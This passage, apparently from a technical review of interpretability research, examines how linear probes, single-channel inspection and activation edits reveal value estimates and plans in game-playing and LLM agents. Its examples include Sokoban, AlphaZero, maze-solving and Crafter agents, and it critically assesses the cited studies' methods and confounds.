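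A value also doesn't belong to any particular square of the board. Researchers could restrict a plan probe to the 32 activations at one square, and its success there was informative because the right answer differed from square to square. A value probe may need activations from the whole board, and one layer of Bush and colleagues' DRC has 2,048 of them. With that many inputs, the probe has many more ways to find something that merely correlates with the value.

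In Sokoban, several quantities rise along with value, so a probe may predict value well by reading one of them instead. In a typical 30-step level, the discounted finishing bonus is worth about 4.1 at the start, 6.5 with 15 steps left and 10 on the last step. The number of boxes on targets rises over the same period, so a probe that only counted boxes could get a respectable r². A probe that tracked elapsed time could too, and this confound is common enough to need its own checks. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) points out, for networks that control robots, that low error on data like the training data shows only that some linear signal correlates with the probed quantity. For example, a probe for the position of the target object might always give the position of a red mug, because the mug was the only target object in its training data.

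When the agent pushes a box into a corner, the number of boxes on targets stays the same, but the value drops sharply because the agent can no longer earn the finishing bonus. Such positions are the best test of whether a probe tracks value or only the box count. A good agent rarely gets into them, so they have little effect on a probe's average score.

### What the probe is trained to predict

The meaning of a high r² also depends on the target. The most direct target is the return that the agent went on to collect. If a probe predicts this on unseen levels, the activations contain information about how the game will turn out under the agent's own policy, which is what V(s) measures. But each observed return is one sample of V(s), so if the game or the policy is random, even a perfect estimate of V(s) will have an r² below 1.

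A probe can also predict returns by separating easy levels from hard ones, without following what happens within a level. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where a probe fitted to the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. The paper instead uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the probe until its answer at each step agrees with the next reward plus its own discounted answer one step later:

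V(h_t) ≈ r_t + γV(h_{t+1})

In the four-square corridor from the first section, the correct values are 10.47 before the first push and 10.9 before the second, which satisfy 10.47 ≈ −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9. A probe that only identified the level would output the same value for both positions, and no single value satisfies the equation at both steps.

Reward can be quite easy to decode. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts the expected reward of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, from its hidden states and some measures of how uncertain its output is. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the target. None of the more flexible probes tested had a higher correlation, although two had slightly smaller average errors. The method is meant to produce value estimates for further training with little computation, so the result gives little evidence about whether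 the model uses this information when it writes an answer.

Researchers can also train the probe to match the critic's output, though the probe will then learn the critic's mistakes too. In the FAR.AI network, the critic is already a linear readout of the final 256 units, so a linear probe on those units can match it perfectly and reveal nothing new. On earlier layers, the probe's score indicates where in the network the critic's estimate forms. This test is most interesting when the policy and critic are separate networks, because training the critic then doesn't change the policy network's weights. If activations in the policy network still predict the critic's output, then training that network to choose good moves was enough to produce the relevant information.

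Finally, an outside program, such as a chess engine, can supply the scores, which gives a standard independent of the network. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about how good a position is by that standard. It doesn't show that they contain the value function of the network's own policy, because the engine may score a position as winning even though the agent would go on to lose from it. A poor fit could mean either that the network lacks the information or that its estimates differ from the engine's.

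All these methods look for value as a separate quantity. In a network that plays Sokoban, the activations that mark the planned path might themselves act as values, and researchers need a different method to test for that.

### Outside scores in chess and poker

AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result between −1 and 1. It computes these from the board through 20 blocks of layers, each with 16,384 activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed these activations for the scores of Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. They trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero, and tested it on 30,000 others.

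They trained a separate probe for every block and for many copies of the network saved during training. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. Scores on both were low for many of the concepts they tested. In a further control, the probe had to predict random labels, and it scored zero everywhere.

Stockfish's total score was fairly easy to decode from AlphaZero's activations. The longer first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), gives an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, in copies trained for at least 64,000 steps. The r² was very low early in training, began to climb substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so this information did not come from human games or Stockfish.

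The probe's largest errors suggest why the fit wasn't better. McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05% of test positions. In 12 of them the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for an imminent capture, because Stockfish's search looks further ahead when the players are exchanging pieces. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so they suggest that its network has to account for some of the exchange. If they are right, the probe may have estimated the value of these positions better than Stockfish did. The gap between 0.75 and 1 is therefore a poor measure of how much information the network lacks.

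McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, predicting AlphaZero's own value output from features that people understand:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. In the simplest version, the list c contains the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the conventional piece values, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen nine. When c instead contained Stockfish's broader concepts, material was an important predictor early in training, but king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

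This regression describes what the value output responds to and doesn't use hidden activations. In AlphaZero, unlike in the Sokoban agents, the value output helps choose the moves.

Neither regression shows that the network uses these quantities. The 2021 version points out that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder correlated with it, and that testing on new positions doesn't help if the correlation holds there too. It is often impossible to change one concept alone. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving it out of danger puts the king in check. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tries to discover concepts in AlphaZero without supervision, instead of testing for ones that people already have.

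Poker players can't see one another's cards, so any value has to be an average over what the others might hold. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style language model on more than two million written records of six-player Texas hold'em. The input hid every player's private cards except player one's. They probed the model for equity, a hand's chance of winning as estimated by simulation. On test hands, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated equity, accounting for about 35% of the variation. The fit was best in the early layers and weakened in later ones.

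This is much weaker evidence than the chess result. The equity probe was a small two-layer neural network, which could do some of the calculation itself. The same type of probe identified the kind of hand (a pair, two pair and so on) with about 98% accuracy, so the cards were readily available to it. Kamel and colleagues report no baseline that predicts equity from the cards alone.

Their own theory suggests a stricter test. Let b(s) be the probability that the true situation is s, given everything seen so far, and let v(s) be the chance of winning in that situation. The overall chance of winning is then

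Σ b(s) v(s)

The chance of winning is a weighted sum of the probabilities b(s). If the activations encode those probabilities linearly, a linear probe should be enough to find it. The result from a nonlinear probe does not test this prediction.

It is also unclear whether the value the probe found is the model's own or that of the simulated players whose hands it was trained on. The model only learned to fill in missing parts of the records, and never played for money or received a reward. Kamel and colleagues generated the hands with simulated players who bet according to equity estimates and a randomly chosen style. Estimating equity would help the model predict these bets, so it would be useful to learn even for a network that makes no decisions of its own.

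### Looking for value without labels

Every method described so far needs someone to supply the right answers. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to do without them in Pong, a game in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. They published the work on the forum LessWrong and describe it as an initial exploration. They trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method, and mostly studied an agent whose policy and critic were separate convolutional networks.

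For comparison, they first trained ordinary supervised probes on every layer, with the critic's output as the label. They report that these probes could identify the value in the policy network too. As explained above, that would be the interesting case, but the evidence is weak. They did not quantify how well any of their probes fitted the critic's output or the actual return. The critic was also a poor target, since it rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could match that pattern closely by detecting where the ball was.

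Their unsupervised method relies on the fact that Pong is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let s be the position from one player's side and s′ the same moment from the other's. A true value function f must then satisfy f(s) = −f(s′). They had two agents play each other, recorded both views at every step, and trained a probe on the activations to minimise this loss, where f′ stands for f(s′):

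L = (f + f′)² + a[(1 − |f|)² + (1 − |f′|)²]

The first term penalises the probe when its two outputs don't sum to zero. A probe that always outputs zero would avoid this penalty. The part in square brackets prevents this by pushing both outputs towards +1 or −1, and the weight a sets how strongly. The method adapts contrast-consistent search, which other researchers developed for language models using pairs of prompts ending in "yes" and "no".

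The trouble is that value isn't the only thing that changes sign when the players swap views:

| What the probe reports | f | f′ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side the ball is on | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| True value, one player slightly ahead | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.28a |
| True value, even position | 0 | 0 | 2a |

In the second row, the two answers cancel out, so the first term is zero. Each answer is 0.8 short of ±1, which adds 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 to the loss. The side the ball is on has zero loss, because it is always one or the other. A probe trained on this loss will therefore learn the ball's position rather than the true value whenever the activations contain both.

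Dumas and colleagues found this in several layers, where their probe detected which side the ball was on or approaching. Changing the weight a didn't help much because, as the table shows, a feature with zero loss has zero loss for every a. The probe could reduce the loss on the true value by exaggerating it, for instance by multiplying everything by five, but its output would then indicate little more than who was ahead. An even position would still have a loss of 2a, and their critic rated most positions as about even.

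They had some success in the late layers of the critic network, with particular versions of the second term. The value is about to become the output there, so it presumably stands out more than the ball. The unsupervised probe didn't find the value in the policy network. They tried to remove the two ball features by normalising the activations, but never tested this thoroughly. They expect that it may be hard to identify every such feature without supervision in a more complex game. The method also needs an opponent, so using it on Sokoban would require some other symmetry.

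The failure is stronger evidence about the loss than about the network. The policy network may or may not contain a value, but the loss's symmetry and push towards ±1 don't single it out. As a better test, one reader of the post suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts and checking whether the probe's output behaves like an expected reward.

### Testing a critic with altered positions

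Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested a critic by changing one thing about a game position and recording how the critic's output changed, without probing any hidden activations. The game was Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement. Each point of health gained adds 0.1 to the reward, and each point lost subtracts 0.1. They trained the agent with PPO for 10 billion steps.

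Before each test, they wrote down how a good value function should rank the altered positions, then counted how often the critic's outputs matched that ranking. For example, the agent can only collect a diamond with an iron pickaxe. They took positions from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, one for each combination of diamond and pickaxe being present or absent. The version with both should have the highest value.

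| What they varied | Expected order | Critic agreed | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Both present is highest | 95.6% of 3,483 positions | 25% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Both present is highest | 87.7% of 6,567 positions | 25% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe is higher | 99.3% of 1,883 positions | 50% |
| Early or late inventory | Late is lower, both early and late in the episode | 89.1% of 10,000 pairs | 25% |

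The diamond result shows that the critic's output depends on the combination of the diamond and the tool, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the critic adds something whenever a diamond is in view. However, the agent was standing in front of the diamond in all these positions, so the critic only had to recognise a reward one move away. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover diamonds further off. Their conclusion that the critic has formed an implicit model of the world seems too strong, because a network could learn which pairs of objects come just before a reward without representing how each action changes the game.

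The inventory result shows how a critic can be accurate for a superficial reason. Because each achievement is rewarded only once, the reward still available shrinks as the episode goes on. This agent has no memory, but its inventory is a good record of what it has already done. The critic's estimates started high and fell to nearly zero, and swapping in a later inventory lowered them even when nothing else changed. This shortcut can produce estimates that conflict with the rules of the game. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the critic typically valued a position with stone and the pickaxe less than one with stone and no pickaxe.

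The agent's behaviour also seemed to match the critic. In 69% of episodes the agent ended the game by walking into lava, and the critic's estimate just beforehand was negative in about 72% of those cases. Naderi and colleagues interpret this as low expected reward driving the agent to end the episode. A simpler explanation is that the rewards led to both the estimate and the action, without either having to cause the other. Losing health reduced the reward and walking into lava did not, so the critic could learn to predict a small loss while the policy learned to avoid that loss by ending the episode. When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared.

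### Values that don't determine the choice

Comparing two actions in the same position removes many of the confounds above. The inventory, the elapsed time and the number of boxes on targets are the same whichever action the agent takes, so they can't explain why one scores higher. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) used this approach on the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B acting as agents. These agents often got stuck. In a simple navigation task, 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's runs included a back-and-forth loop. Luo and colleagues asked whether such an agent fails to work out which move is better, or works it out but doesn't use the result.

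The navigation task, Grid, takes place on a 5×5 board with obstacles. At each step the model receives the contents of the four neighbouring squares, along with a record of everything it has seen so far. The target for the probe was

V(s,a) = −d(s_a, g)

where s_a is the square that move a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map seen so far, counting unseen squares as free. A linear probe predicted this number for all four moves at once, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Luo and colleagues trained the probe on 1,200 maps and kept 200 for validation and testing. In the ranking test, the probe was correct if it gave its highest score to the best move.

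In the second task, WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits an instruction, and the final reward depends on how well its purchase matches. There is no map from which to work out the right answer, so Luo and colleagues estimated Q(s,a) for the model's own policy. They took pages where the model might click on one of several products, let it continue 40 times after each click, and averaged the final rewards. They then trained a linear classifier to take the difference between the activations at two products' identifiers in the prompt and predict which product had the higher average. The classifier was right about 80% of the time.

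They then compared the probe's choice with the model's choice in the same states:

| Model | Grid: only the probe was right | Grid: only the model was right | WebShop: only the probe was right | WebShop: only the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

So in at least a third of the states, a weighted sum of the activations could identify the better action, but the model chose a worse one. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. It is direct evidence that a value decodable from an agent's activations need not determine what the agent does.

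It is less certain whether the models had already computed these values or the probe did. The researchers fitted the probe to their definition of a good action, and nobody had trained the models on it, so it isn't surprising that the probe did better. Another linear probe could recover the contents of 96% to 98% of the squares on the map, so the value probe may have done some of the distance calculation in its own weights. Luo and colleagues compared their probes with simple rules, such as the straight-line count of squares to the goal and the overlap in wording between a product and the instruction. A further probe for the distance from every square clearly beat the straight-line count where a known obstacle forced a detour, which suggests that the activations contain more than the goal's location. A probe trained directly on the map would have been a stricter control, like the raw-board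 baseline that Bush and colleagues used.

The two targets also differ in whose value they measure. The distance in Grid is the value for an agent that always takes the shortest path, but for an agent that keeps walking in loops, a good first move may lead to no better result than a bad one. The WebShop target doesn't have this problem, but the selection of states makes its gap harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues kept only states where the model sometimes clicked on different products when sampled repeatedly. In these states, its preferred choice was the better one only about half the time.

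If the decoded value directly affected the choice, changing it should change the choice. Luo and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction that raises the probe's score for the better action, by an amount scaled to the probe. This had little effect on the models' preferences. Larger shifts in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently.

They had more success with a direction taken from natural changes in the activations. In Grid, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. For each pair they recorded the changes in the decoded values, Δv, and in the activations, Δh, then fitted a matrix B so that BΔv came close to Δh. To favour an action, they multiplied B by the desired change in value and added the result to the activations. In the later layers, this shifted the models' preferences more reliably than the probe's direction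 did, or than random or shuffled directions of the same size.

When the probe chose which action to favour and B supplied the change, the smaller Qwen model's success rate on 100 test maps rose from 14% to 30%. The other two models gained six and nine percentage points. In WebShop, the 32B model improved most, with its average reward rising from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the gain in Grid may have come from another step in the procedure, which replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the valid move that the probe scored highest.

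A value probe's weights point in whatever direction best predicts the target, but later layers may respond to a different direction. If editing the activations along the probe's direction has no effect, the network may still be using the same information in another form.

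## Reading plans from single channels

Sometimes a researcher can look at one channel instead of fitting a probe. This is the same as using a linear probe with a weight of 1 on that channel and 0 on the others. Such a probe has no weights to fit, so it can't do any of the puzzle-solving itself. This method only works if the network keeps the quantity in one channel instead of spreading it over many.

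### Why one channel can be enough

A channel in a convolutional layer keeps the layout of the board because kernels act locally. A researcher can therefore overlay the channel's activations on a picture of the level and see whether the strongest ones follow a wall, a box or a route. This doesn't work for a fully connected layer, such as the DRC's final block of 256 units, because the order of the units is arbitrary.

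The layout alone doesn't explain why a single channel should mean anything. The DRC's encoder has only linear layers, so you could replace two of its channels with their sum and difference, adjust the next kernels to undo the mixing, and get the same moves. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore don't try to interpret the encoder's channels one by one.

The three main layers are different, because they apply tanh to each channel separately. Suppose two channels hold 3 and 1, which tanh turns into 0.995 and 0.762. If the channels held their sum and difference instead, 4 and 2, tanh would give 0.999 and 0.964, and undoing the mixing afterwards would give 0.98 and 0.02. The results differ, so it matters which quantities the channels hold. This may make training more likely to give a useful quantity its own channel, but doesn't guarantee it.

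### Channels that track the cheese in a maze

The approach had already worked on a network that guides a mouse to a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

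A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose activations followed it. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations are at the cheese's position.

To test the label, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. If the channels contained only the cheese's position, the second figure should be close to zero.

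A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the second maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Much of the cheese channels' effect on this measure therefore doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest they may have picked channels that strongly influence moves in general.

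They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest path from the start to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n moves:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13×13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all squares when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1 in each of the 11 channels. This difference compounds over many moves. If the agent made each correct move with probability 0.647, it would walk a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. Mini and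 colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese outside these channels. Another possibility is that one strong activation is a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

Another edit changed the whole layer using a "cheese vector", which is the layer's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as expected if the layer marks places on a map.

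These channels represent the location of a goal, not a plan for reaching it. A plan has to account for the walls, because moving one wall can change the whole route. But when Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from a maze with different walls, the agent usually made the same choice as long as the cheese was in the same place.

Near the output, the same network has channels that indicate the next move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project published on the Alignment Forum, compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, where the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was strongly active when the way was up, and channel 73 when it was right. In mazes where the cheese was outside the area where it appeared in training and channel 73 was strongly active, the agent went right 98%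 of the time, although the cheese was that way in only 33% of cases. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, channel 121 mostly pushed the agent up towards the wrong corner, and setting it to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

So some channels in the maze network represent the destination and others the next step, but none of those described represents the moves in between. Other agents may not have channels specialised in this way. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze work to an agent with several things to collect. The agent's choice of target depended mainly on regions of strongly negative activation rather than on specialised channels. Activation in these regions became much more positive as the agent collected things.

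### The 96 channels of the Sokoban network

The FAR.AI network has only 1.28 million parameters, according to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk. That is about a hundredth of the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its three layers each output 32 channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by hand. They watched each channel while the agent played, guessed what it represented, and tested the guess on further levels or by changing the activations. They sorted the channels into seven groups:

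| Group | What a strong activation at a square means | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Agent-movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent is here and will move in the channel's direction next | 4 |
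| Pooled next action | The agent's next move is in the channel's direction, wherever it is | 4 |
| Entity | There is a target here, or in some channels a box or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 path channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version of the study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is named after them.

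A strong activation can be negative. Channel L1H17 (layer 1, counting from 0, output h, channel 17) marks future downward pushes with negative activations, while L0H13 marks upward pushes with positive ones. The sign makes no difference to the network, since a negative weight in the next kernel can reverse it. But a researcher who looked only for positive activations would miss some of the clearest channels. Some combined channels use both signs. In L1H4, positive activations mark boxes that will go left and negative ones mark boxes that will go right. Other combined channels, such as L1H8, are harder to summarise. L1H8 responds to downward and upward box pushes with opposite signs, and also to downward moves by the agent.

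The next-action channels explain why a probe could decode the agent's next move at every square of the board. All eight are in the last layer. The four grid-next-action channels pick out the next move at the agent's own square. Pooling then spreads that signal to every square of the four pooled-next-action channels, which the final block uses to choose the move. The next-action channels play a similar role to channels 121 and 73 in the maze network. The maze studies found no counterpart to the path channels, which lay out the route square by square.

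### Maps that are out of place

In most channels, the whole pattern is one square away from the part of the board it describes. This costs the network nothing, because the next kernel can move the pattern back. It can easily mislead a researcher, though, who may see a route running through a wall. Here is an invented example of a box-right channel that is shifted up by one square:

```
future box-right pushes     channel activations
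0  0  0  0                  0  0.8  0.9  0
0  1  1  0                  0  0    0    0
0  0  0  0                  0  0    0    0
```

Taufeeque and colleagues found the shifts with linear regression. They described every square with 17 features. Five come from the current board: whether the square holds the agent, bare floor, a box on a target, a box off a target or an empty target. The other twelve come from what the agent does later. For each of the four directions, they record whether a box will leave the square that way, whether the agent will, and whether that direction is the agent's next move (in which case the feature is on at every square). The regression then predicts the activation at a shifted position:

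h(r + Δr, c + Δc) ≈ b + w₁f₁(r, c) + … + w₁₇f₁₇(r, c)

Here r and c are the row and column, f₁ to f₁₇ are the features, and Δr and Δc each range from −2 to 2. They fitted the weights for each of the 25 possible shifts and kept the shift with the smallest error. In the example, the best fit using only the box-right feature has a total squared error of about 1.16 without a shift. With the channel moved down by one square, the fit predicts 0.85 for both active squares and the error drops to 0.005.

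In the published results, 71 of the 96 channels are shifted. All but one of these are shifted up, left or both, and only one is shifted by more than one square in either direction. The common direction may come from the encoder's 4×4 kernels, which have no central square and so extend further to one side than the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that they checked all 96 shifts by eye and found them correct. However, their informal notes give different shifts for a few channels, including the box-movement channels L1H13 and L1H14. A one-square error would matter little for seeing that a channel contains a route, but it would matter for editing the route at a particular square.

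### Moves soon and moves later

The six box-down channels differ from one another. To see how, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel's current activations predict moves different numbers of steps ahead. For example, for a box-down channel and a horizon of 20 steps, the positive squares are those from which the agent pushes a box down 20 steps later. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random positive square has a stronger activation than a random negative one. A channel with no information about the moves scores 0.5.

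AUC needs no threshold or fitted weights, which makes it convenient for comparing channels. But when positive squares are rare, it can make a channel seem better at identifying them than it is. If only one square on a 64-square board is correct, an AUC of 0.95 means that about three wrong squares, on average, have stronger activations than the right one.

The channels fall into two kinds. Short-term channels predict box moves over roughly the next 10 steps with an AUC above 0.95, and several exceed 0.99 for the next move. Long-term channels are better at predicting moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away, where their AUC approaches or passes 0.95. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels and one of the 10 agent-movement channels are long-term. The two kinds overlap somewhat. The long-term channel L0H14 fades as the short-term channels begin to represent the same push, while L0H24 stays active.

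The long-term channels are most useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. In this invented position, 1 and 2 are boxes, T marks a target and x is an empty square:

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  2  .  .
.  1  x  .  T
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  T  .  .
```

Suppose the agent pushes box 1 to the right through x, spends about 20 moves on boxes elsewhere, and then pushes box 2 down through x. Before it starts, the complete plan has two arrows at x, one pointing right and one pointing down. The probes of Bush and colleagues can't show both, because they assign one class to each square. Their correct answer at x is RIGHT until box 1 has left and DOWN afterwards. Separate channels can hold both arrows at once:

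| Channel, at square x | Before box 1 leaves x | After box 1 leaves x |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term box-right | Active | Inactive |
| Long-term box-down | Active | Active, or fading |
| Short-term box-down | Inactive | Active |

Taufeeque and colleagues found this pattern in real play. They took squares where the agent made a move in another direction at time 0 and a downward move later, and averaged the three short-term and the three long-term box-down channels separately. The long-term channels were active well before time 0, while the short-term ones became active only after the first move was over. This average over many squares is stronger evidence than a few hand-picked levels.

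The averages alone could also fit a network that computes the downward push afresh once the first box is gone. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore traced what makes the short-term channels rise, and found that the transfer from the long-term channels runs mainly through the gate j, which controls how much new content a memory cell takes in. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so an early "down" would compete with the "right" that the agent needs first. Holding "down" in the long-term channels until the first box is gone avoids this competition, because those channels take no part in it.

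The two kinds of channel add rough timing to the map of arrows that the probes decoded, but they don't specify which box the agent will push first when several pushes are all far off. The agent sometimes pushes one box for a few steps, moves on to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how the network decides when to switch.

Time horizons don't explain all the duplication, because several short-term channels cover the same direction. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the extra copies make the plan grow faster. Each kernel reaches only one square, but copies in different layers can let a path advance several times within one move. On a 20×20 level, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

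### How well the labels fit

The regression used to find the shifts also provides a check on the labels. If a channel represents future moves, the features should predict its activations well. Taufeeque and colleagues computed the correlation between predicted and actual activations for each channel, then repeated the regression with only the five features of the current board. These are the averages for each group, where 100% would be a perfect fit:

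| Group | All 17 features | Current board only |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Box-movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent-movement, including next-action channels | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Unlabelled | 40.2% | 15.5% |

The regression results support the box-movement and entity labels. The current board alone accounts for nearly all of the correlation for entity channels, while adding future moves more than triples the correlation for box-movement channels. The paper's text overstates this contrast by putting the board-only correlation below 20% for all channels, which the group averages contradict. The board-only regression is also a weak baseline, because it can't account for nearby walls.

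Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds. Their features are either on or off, but activations grow gradually as a plan forms, and a channel may represent routes that the agent considers and drops. The features also don't distinguish a push two steps away from one forty steps away. These are good reasons to expect an imperfect fit even from a correct label, but they apply equally to the unlabelled channels, so they don't help distinguish labelled channels from unlabelled ones.

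The combined channels differ little from the unlabelled ones. Their averages are less than eight points apart, and their medians, calculated from the published figures for each channel, are 46% and 42%. Eleven of the 29 combined channels fit worse than the average unlabelled channel. Adding the future moves to the regression raises the correlation by about 25 points in both groups. The best-fitting combined channel, L2H17 at 95%, is a poor example of a path because it mostly marks targets.

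The notes on the unlabelled channels also contain guesses about routes, such as "some box-left-moves?" for L0H0. The paper's list of labels describes these channels as not very useful, but its main text says their activations are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. In many cases, the choice between "combined" and "unlabelled" was evidently close.

A few channels seem to contain something other than routes. In L1H9, the activations along the outer walls rise steadily during the episode. In L2H25, the activation at one square stays negative and constant for the first half of an episode and then climbs. It is unclear from the notes whether it tracks value or the number of steps. Both channels are in the combined group. A linear probe for value could pick up elapsed time from channels like these.

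The blurred boundary between path channels and other channels also affects experiments that compare the damage from disrupting all 59 path channels with the damage from disrupting the other 37. If some of the 37 hold parts of the plan, disrupting them damages the plan too, and the comparison understates how much the agent depends on it. Disrupting path channels such as L2H17 also removes information about where the targets are, which makes the comparison overstate that dependence.

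## Editing activations to test whether the plan is used

Probes and channel maps show that a network contains information about its later moves, but they only observe the activations, so they can't show that the network relies on this information. To test that, a researcher edits, without changing the board, the activations that seem to hold the plan and checks whether the agent's moves change to match the edited plan.

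### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can't distinguish between two quantities that always occur together. Suppose a network has two channels, a and b, which are both +1 at squares from which a box will be pushed right and −1 at all other squares. The next layer uses only a, and its score for moving right is 2a. A probe can predict the push perfectly from a, b, or their average.

Now take a square where both channels are −1, so the score for moving right is −2. For each probe, make the smallest edit that raises its output from −1 to +1:

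| Probe | (a, b) after the edit | Score for moving right |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 0.5a + 0.5b | (1, 1) | 2 |
| b | (−1, 1) | −2 |

The third probe is as accurate as the others, but editing along its weights doesn't change the move. In a real network, a channel like b might serve only the critic. Training can still produce a probe like the third. Taufeeque and colleagues penalized the sum of the absolute values of their probes' weights, but in this example that sum is 1 for all three probes, so the penalty wouldn't favor any of them.

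An edit may fail to change the agent's moves even if the network uses the plan, because the network has other copies of the plan that the researcher didn't edit. This is a real possibility in a network with 20 box-movement channels spread over three layers. A large edit may also push the activations far outside their usual range and change the agent's moves just by disrupting the network. An edit is therefore a good test only if the researcher predicts a particular change in behaviour and compares the result with other edits of the same size.

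### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent could reach the same result by a short route or a long one. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and two paths lead there. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either of two routes. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They drew 25 levels of each type and used each in eight orientations, for 200 levels per type.

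They edited the agent's cell state with the weight vectors of their 1x1 probes. To make the network represent a square as belonging to class k, they added that class's vector to the 32 activations g at the square:

g′ = g + w_k

This edit is fairly crude. In the four-channel example used earlier to explain probes, g was (2, 0, 1, −1) and the probe predicted LEFT. Adding the UP vector, (0, 1, 0.5, 0), raises the logit for UP from 0.5 to 1.75, but it also raises the logit for LEFT from 2 to 2.5, so the probe still predicts LEFT. The prediction changes to UP only if the researcher multiplies the UP vector by more than 2 before adding it.

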